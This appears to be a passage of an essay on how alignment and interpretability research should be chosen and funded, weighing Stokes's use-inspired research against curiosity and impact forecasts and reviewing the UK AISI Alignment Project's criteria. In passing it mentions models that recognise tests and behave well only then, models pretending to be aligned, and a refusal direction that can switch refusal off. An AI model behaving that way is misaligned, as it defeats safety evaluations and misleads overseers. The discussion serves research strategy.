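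*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reaches a similar view through pragmatism, the philosophical tradition in which William James and John Dewey judged ideas mainly by their practical consequences. On this view, two explanations of a network that support the same predictions and interventions are equivalent, even if they differ about its "true" computation. The paper warns that without discipline, pragmatism can become an excuse for vagueness, letting researchers claim success on easy proxies and avoid harder questions about generalisation. It proposes judging a description of a network's internals partly by which questions about interventions researchers can answer with it, such as what the model will do if they change one part and leave the rest alone.

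This makes it possible to test the claim "we learned something about the model". A researcher who understands her steering vector should be able to predict which other behaviours it will change and when it will stop working. She can report whether those predictions held, separately from any improvement in the metric. If reviewers insisted on both results, that would answer much of yogesh's objection, though reviewers in a hurry may well look only at the improvement.

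Researchers can also end up pursuing a metric instead of their goal when that goal is understanding rather than practical use, as happened in Google DeepMind's 2024 work on sparse autoencoders. Orgad and her co-authors would ask what action the better scores made possible, and Moshkovitz and her co-authors would ask what problem the scores were supposed to measure. Asking either question might have led the researchers to end that work sooner.

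yogesh gives natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic announced in May 2026, as an example of the trap. An autoencoder learns to compress its input and then rebuild the input from the compressed version. In this kind, as the name indicates, the compressed version is ordinary language, so people can read it.

Reconstruction is an imperfect measure of understanding. If one network can rebuild a model's internal activity from a sentence, the sentence must carry information about that activity. But as with the concepts in a Predictive Concept Decoder, the words might mislead people about what that information is. To test this, a researcher could change the sentence, for example by replacing "suspects a test" with "expects a real user", rebuild the activity from the new version and see whether the model then behaves as the words imply.

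These autoencoders don't belong to any of Stokes's cells, but research that uses them does. Someone who used them to find out how a model represents being watched would be looking for an explanation, while someone who used them only to flag suspicious conversations would be looking for a fix and might reasonably not care why the flags were accurate until they stopped being accurate. Stokes's question about understanding helps distinguish these cases, since an improved score would look the same in both.

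### Two approaches among six

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey published in November, lists six approaches, including the pragmatic and ambitious ones. The other four involve studying how models develop during training, tracing the causes of a model's behaviour over time, asking models to interpret themselves, and automating interpretation. Several of these combine understanding and use. For instance, someone who studies training may want both to know why an ability appears suddenly and to forecast the next one.

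In the survey, Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer, which the use-inspired proposal largely assumes. They hope it does, because tests of behaviour can miss a model that is only pretending to be aligned. But they think it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for the failures that other methods handle badly. They also list false confidence among the field's risks, because a partial explanation can lead people to trust a model more than they would with no explanation.

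They treat how to divide resources between the approaches as an open challenge. The advice to do use-inspired basic research is about how to design a project, so it doesn't settle this. A funder with money for ten more researchers still has to decide how many should study released models, how many should train simpler ones that people can fully explain, and how many should help engineers use what the others find.

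## Does the scheme remove the conflict between curiosity and impact stories?

Someone who asks a researcher for an impact story may want to know what use she has in mind, why the answer to her question would matter, or the steps by which her result would make AI less dangerous. A researcher doing use-inspired basic research can answer the first two questions, but nothing in Stokes's definition requires her to answer the third, which calls for a forecast. His scheme therefore removes the conflict between curiosity and the first two demands, but not the conflict between curiosity and forecasting.

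### Motive, question and forecast

Suppose a researcher wants to find out how a language model represents that it is being tested. She wants people to be able to trust safety tests, and she chose this question because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. She could truthfully state both the use and the reason on her first day. To forecast the impact, she would have to predict whether she will find the representation, whether auditors can suppress it without changing anything else, whether the company will act on what they then see, and whether this will prevent any harm. She may have a rough idea of her chances of finding the representation, but she can hardly know what the company will do with a result that doesn't exist yet.

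A researcher can care about AI safety without choosing a good question. She may worry about AI every day and still study whatever part of an old model is easiest to explain. A physicist who never thinks about safety can also end up working on an important question because the head of her team picked it.

Motive is probably the least useful of these things for a funder to ask about. In a 2024 debate over how to define alignment research, Richard Ngo feared that a definition based on motives would send grants to people who profess the right beliefs. The commenter who had proposed such a definition agreed that funders should judge whether the research looks useful, whatever the researcher intends.

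Stokes's scheme is a good answer to anyone who thinks a researcher has to choose between curiosity and use, since Pasteur's work on fermentation combined both. But Ngo's remark about Newton and Darwin was mainly an objection to forecasts of impact. Someone can agree that neither man could have predicted how his theory would change the world and still believe that researchers should pick questions whose answers would matter.

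Ngo also mentioned the "sense of scarcity and tension" that comes from considering only plans that might work within ten years. This psychological claim may apply even to a researcher who makes no forecasts but keeps an urgent danger in mind. Pasteur's career shows that a practical aim need not spoil a scientist's curiosity, but it can't rule out that an urgent aim sometimes does.

Choosing a question because its answer would matter already takes a little forecasting. This was easy for Pasteur because anyone could see that knowing the cause of anthrax would help sheep farmers. It is harder in alignment, where people disagree about what the dangerous systems will look like. To justify working on logical uncertainty, agent theorists had to argue that future designers would need a theory of it, and that argument is part of an impact story.

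Even when the question clearly matters, the researcher's method may not be the best way to answer it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing interpretability with alternative methods in every application that bears on safety. For instance, reading a model's written reasoning might be a much easier way to find out whether it recognises a test. A funder could reasonably ask for that comparison without asking what will happen after the research succeeds.

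### What it costs to keep a use in view

Even if curiosity and use can go together, keeping a use in view rules out some of the questions a researcher would otherwise have followed, and she may miss discoveries as a result. Whether the restriction is worthwhile depends on how many discoveries she loses and how much more often the remaining ones prove useful.

The following example uses invented numbers. A project's value is the chance that it produces an important insight multiplied by the chance that the insight can be used to make AI safer.

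| | Chance of an insight | Chance that it is usable | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Free curiosity** | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| **Use-inspired research** | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.016 |
| **Use-inspired research with a required forecast** | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.010 |

Here use-inspired research is worth 3.2 times as much as free curiosity, although it produces fewer insights. The advantage disappears if keeping a use in view cuts the researcher's chance of an insight by three-quarters, to 0.025, since 0.025 × 0.20 is 0.005, the same as for free curiosity.

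The row with a required forecast shows why people who agree about use-inspired research can still disagree about impact stories. A funder who requires a forecast will mostly get projects whose uses are easy to foresee. More of the insights from these projects prove usable, but researchers have to abandon the questions whose uses nobody can predict yet. In this example, requiring a forecast is worthwhile only if the chance of an insight stays above 0.032.

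Nobody has measured these chances for alignment research. The fourfold difference in usability may be too large, given that patents cited research from 35% of the disease-oriented medical grants and 30% of the others, a ratio of about 1.2. Those percentages include grants that led to no discovery, so they correspond to the last column of the table, where the ratio is 3.2.

The example also treats every usable insight as equally valuable. If insights from free curiosity were worth, on average, more than 3.2 times as much as the others, free curiosity would produce more value. People who cite Newton and Darwin are making roughly this claim. Google DeepMind phrases the objection in terms of "heavier tails", meaning that a few results of basic science are worth vastly more than the rest.

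### Whether the label excludes anything

Almost anyone in alignment can name a use for their research, even if it's only a future safety case. Critics can therefore object that "use-inspired" already describes everyone's work, so advising people to do use-inspired research changes nothing.

As with Pasteur, one can ask whether the researcher would have chosen a different question with a different use in mind. If the researcher who studies how models recognise tests had instead wanted to make models cheaper to run, she would have had no reason to look at test recognition, so the use she had in mind did guide her choice.

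Ngo raised a case in 2024 that fails this test. He imagined someone who trains a new frontier model so that alignment researchers can study it, and he guessed that some people who scale up models at Anthropic think of their work this way. If this person wanted to make money instead, she would presumably train much the same model. Her stated use may be sincere, but it has little influence on what she does. So the label excludes some work, at least when people apply it strictly.

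The test is less fair to very general research. Leo Gao wants to understand networks completely because he expects this to help with many safety problems, including ones nobody has encountered yet. Because general knowledge has many uses, someone who wanted complete understanding to build better products might start with the same small networks. Gao would then fail the test even though his reasons are good.

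A funder can't observe what a researcher would have done with a different aim, and applicants have good reason to overstate how much usefulness guides them. It might help to ask an applicant for a question she found as interesting as the proposed one but gave up because its answer wouldn't matter. A researcher guided by usefulness should have several examples. She could make one up, but inventing a convincing example is harder than adding a sentence about safety to the end of an application. The funder could also ask what result would make her drop the project. If she would continue no matter what she learned about its usefulness, then usefulness is probably not guiding her.

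### Discoveries with no use in view

Some discoveries come from people who weren't looking for anything useful, and an institution that funded only use-inspired research would miss them. Computational mechanics, for example, would not have qualified as alignment research under any version of Stokes's test when physicists developed it.

Bau uses the story of Galileo's telescope to defend this kind of curiosity, but he begins with the spectacle makers of Venice. By 1600, artisans on the island of Murano were grinding fine glass into lenses that corrected eyesight. In 1608 the Dutch spectacle maker Hans Lipperhey applied for a patent on an instrument for seeing distant things. Galileo heard about it the following year, built his own within days, and soon raised the magnification from three times to twenty by grinding his own lenses from Murano glass. He could see Jupiter's moons only because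 artisans in a useful trade had learned to make very good glass.

This is an example of the route from technology to understanding in Stokes's second diagram. It suggests that research with no practical goal may do best alongside research that has one, because the practical research supplies its instruments. Bau's lab does both kinds of research. He gave his talk to defend the purely scientific questions, but he considers helping people learn from AI the most important part of the lab's work.

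The usual reply to the objection is that funders should set aside a share of their money for research with no intended use. Stokes would have agreed, since he wanted pure research to continue. But if use-inspired research is worth more than three times as much per project, it isn't obvious why a funder should spend anything on pure research.

One reason is that everyone may be wrong about which questions matter. Suppose a funder has money for 100 independent projects, and use the invented values above. If all 100 are use-inspired, the chance of at least one usable insight is 1 − 0.984^100, or about 80%. If 20 follow free curiosity instead, the chance falls to about 75%. Now suppose there is a 40% chance that the field has misjudged what dangerous AI will be like, and that none of the use-inspired projects would then help. The chance of at least one usable insight becomes 60% of 80%, or 48%,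 if all the projects are use-inspired. With 20 curiosity-driven projects it is about 49%, because together those projects still have a 10% chance of success if the field is wrong. The two plans are equally good when the chance of such a shared mistake is about one in three.

The share therefore works as insurance, and it is worth funding only if the funder seriously doubts the field's judgement. That doubt seems reasonable in alignment, because nobody has seen the systems people worry about most. The calculation also depends on the curiosity-driven projects not sharing the field's mistakes, and they might share them if the same people choose the projects.

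Someone still has to decide which curious people to fund. A reader of Bau's talk suggested that Galileo was drawn to Jupiter partly by the prospect of a definite answer to a question that people could previously only speculate about. A funder can look for that prospect without asking whether the research will be useful. Neural networks may offer the prospect of definite answers to some old questions about thought, because researchers can inspect every step of a network's calculation, which they can't do with a brain.

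Google DeepMind's team thinks curiosity already attracts too many people, and it takes a less generous view of the share. It also thinks that working out which ideas are great is harder than persevering with one. A fixed share would partly address the concern about overcrowding, since it can set a maximum as well as a minimum.

### Uses that make AI more dangerous

The use axis of Stokes's table shows whether research has a practical use in view, but not whether that use is good or bad. The physics of the Manhattan Project therefore falls in the same cell as a study of deadly bacteria aimed at developing a vaccine.

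The same finding can serve opposite uses. Discovering a direction that controls a model's refusals helped researchers understand refusal, but also showed anyone with a copy of such a model how to switch refusal off. Barez and colleagues list malicious exploitation among the risks of mechanistic interpretability.

Understanding how models work can also speed up AI progress in general. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) reports that interpretability had historically done little to make AI more capable, but lists some recent exceptions. Research on induction heads inspired improvements in model design. These are parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the word that followed it will come next. The logit lens, which reads a model's provisional prediction of the next word from its middle layers, inspired ways to make models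 more efficient.

*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* describes two stories that researchers could tell themselves about the same project. In the first, they think "I'm working on pure alignment research to save the world". In the second, they are building tools for AI companies to repurpose for better products. The essay asks how enthusiastic they would remain if they believed the second story, and warns that companies have commercial reasons to steer idealistic people towards safety work that also improves capabilities. A researcher who believes the first story has a use in mind and a question that matters, so Stokes's scheme gives her no reason to consider the second.

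One commenter under Google DeepMind's post asked whether curiosity had caused the danger from AI, and would hesitate to encourage even safety researchers to follow their curiosity. The commenter thought some of their own interests, such as early cryptocurrency, might have done more harm than good.

Ngo had replied that the field put its curiosity about thought aside when it turned to ever larger networks. To test this, he suggested finding out whether people had once avoided deep learning because it offered no insight into how thinking works. He suspected that they had, but he hadn't looked it up. If he is right, curiosity about the mind may have delayed the approach that now worries people. This would be a fair defence of past curiosity about the mind, but it wouldn't show that understanding today's networks is safe, since induction heads show that such understanding can help improve the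 same kind of network.

The commenter was particularly worried about illegible problems, which are different from the illegible research that engineers can't follow. *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see that it is unsolved. They are unlikely to release a system until its legible problems are solved. Solving one therefore removes an obstacle to release, but the system may still have other problems that its developers don't recognise. On this argument, working on the most legible safety problems may do no good, or may even do harm.

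This is a serious difficulty for the advice to choose questions whose answers would matter, because the answers to legible problems matter most visibly. But the argument holds only if companies delay release until those problems are solved. If competition would have led a company to release the system anyway, solving the problem makes the release safer without making it happen sooner.

Ngo and Rohin Shah disagreed about how to respond to the risk of doing harm. Ngo thought that agent theory and mechanistic interpretability were about the only parts of AI safety that seemed robustly good, because a researcher has to attempt something principled to be confident of doing good. Shah thought that any reasonable part of the field had at least a 10% chance of making things worse, including scientific work, though he considered that less likely to do harm than the rest. He was willing to accept the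 risk.

Suppose that in the invented example an insight also has a 10% chance of leading to a harmful use, which does as much damage as a good use does good. The value of the use-inspired project falls to 0.08 × (0.20 − 0.10), or 0.008. The value of free curiosity falls to 0.10 × (0.05 − 0.10), or −0.005, so research isn't safe merely because the researcher has no use in mind. But insights that are easy to apply may also be easy to misuse. If the chance of a harmful use is 25% for the use-inspired project, its value falls to −0.004.

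To estimate the chance of a harmful use, a researcher has to forecast who else could use her result and what they would do with it. So the danger of harmful uses is a reason to demand more of an impact story than Stokes did. She may only need to say who could use the result first, and whether it would help them build a more capable model sooner than it would help anyone make one safer.

Even a careful forecast would miss some harms. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes how the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz used the field's modest progress to argue against regulation in 2023, falsely claiming that recent advances had resolved the problem of AI models being black boxes. The researchers who made that progress could hardly have predicted that someone would exaggerate it for this purpose.

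### What the Alignment Project asked of applicants

In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, opened the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research. It began with £15 million and offered most projects between £50,000 and £1 million. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the fund's first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. The fund's published criteria show which parts of an impact story a funder wants.

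AISI did not ask applicants about their motives. The application form, as described in *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, covers what problem they want to solve, why it is important and relevant to the fund's priorities, how they would solve it, and what would be new about the work. AISI also invited people from other fields who had never considered alignment, so a physicist interested only in physics could apply.

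But she had to show that her question mattered. Projects had to address how to stop AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security, even if the systems try to, or how to design systems that don't try to. AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists questions for particular disciplines, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, but projects on other questions are also welcome if they bear on these two challenges. A researcher driven only by curiosity, like Bohr, could therefore get a grant if he or somebody else noticed how his question bore on them.

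The demand for a forecast was looser. AISI's *How to apply* lists being "actionable" as one of five criteria for proposals and tells applicants to outline "pathways for impact", including how they will publish their findings, share them with the people who need them "and/or" apply them in practice. On a literal reading, a plan to publish a paper and brief a regulator might be enough. Such a plan covers how a result reaches its users, but not whether they will act on it or whether their actions will prevent any harm, which are usually the weakest parts of an impact story.

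| | Use in mind | Question whose answer would matter | Forecast of the path to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stokes's definition** | Yes, perhaps only the funder's | Yes | No |
| **Focused interpretability projects** | Yes | Yes | Yes, before the work starts |
| **Exploratory interpretability projects** | Yes | Loosely, through the choice of setting | Not at the start |
| **The Alignment Project** | Not required of the applicant | Yes | Partly |

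Applicants must still forecast their work's impact, despite the loose wording. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) states that applications must pass all five criteria, so even a brilliant proposal should fail if it has no pathway for impact. But the document expresses no preference between theory and experiment, or between immediate and long-term effects, and it accepts a research paper as a deliverable. A proposal for work like logical induction might have passed if it had explained why designers of future AI systems would need the theory.

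Applicants had to predict their results more precisely than their impact. The feasibility criterion required clearly defined objectives, methods and expected outcomes, and the form required a timetable of deliverables. The fund normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on their milestones. Its projects should generally last 6 to 24 months, although AISI recommended 4 to 6 months for those it funds directly.

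These rules may restrict curiosity more than the request for pathways to impact does. When Jack Lindsey's colleagues began their open-ended study of the Assistant character, they could have explained why it matters what that character is, but they would have struggled to list deliverables. AISI also wanted original proposals that went beyond incremental improvements, and researchers find it hardest to state expected outcomes for that kind of work. How much the rules restrict curiosity depends largely on how easily researchers can change their milestones during a project.

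AISI gave each shortlisted applicant a research sponsor, who advised on the full proposal but did not sit on the panel that assessed it. This is sensible, because someone who knows alignment well can trace a path from a mathematician's theorem to a safety problem better than the mathematician can. But AISI also applied the five criteria to the short first-stage application, before anyone had a sponsor. People from other fields, whom AISI particularly wanted to attract, therefore had to describe their pathways for impact when they knew least about them.

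None of the five criteria covers whether the results could also make AI more capable. The fund's scope gives some protection, because projects must aim to reduce the risks from misaligned systems. But a project with that aim can still produce a finding that, like induction heads, is also useful for making AI more capable. AISI lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the fund's backers, and it offers some recipients private investment to bring alignment products to market, so the results would quickly reach people who could use them for safety or capabilities. AISI could address this by adding a question to the form about who else might use the findings and for what.
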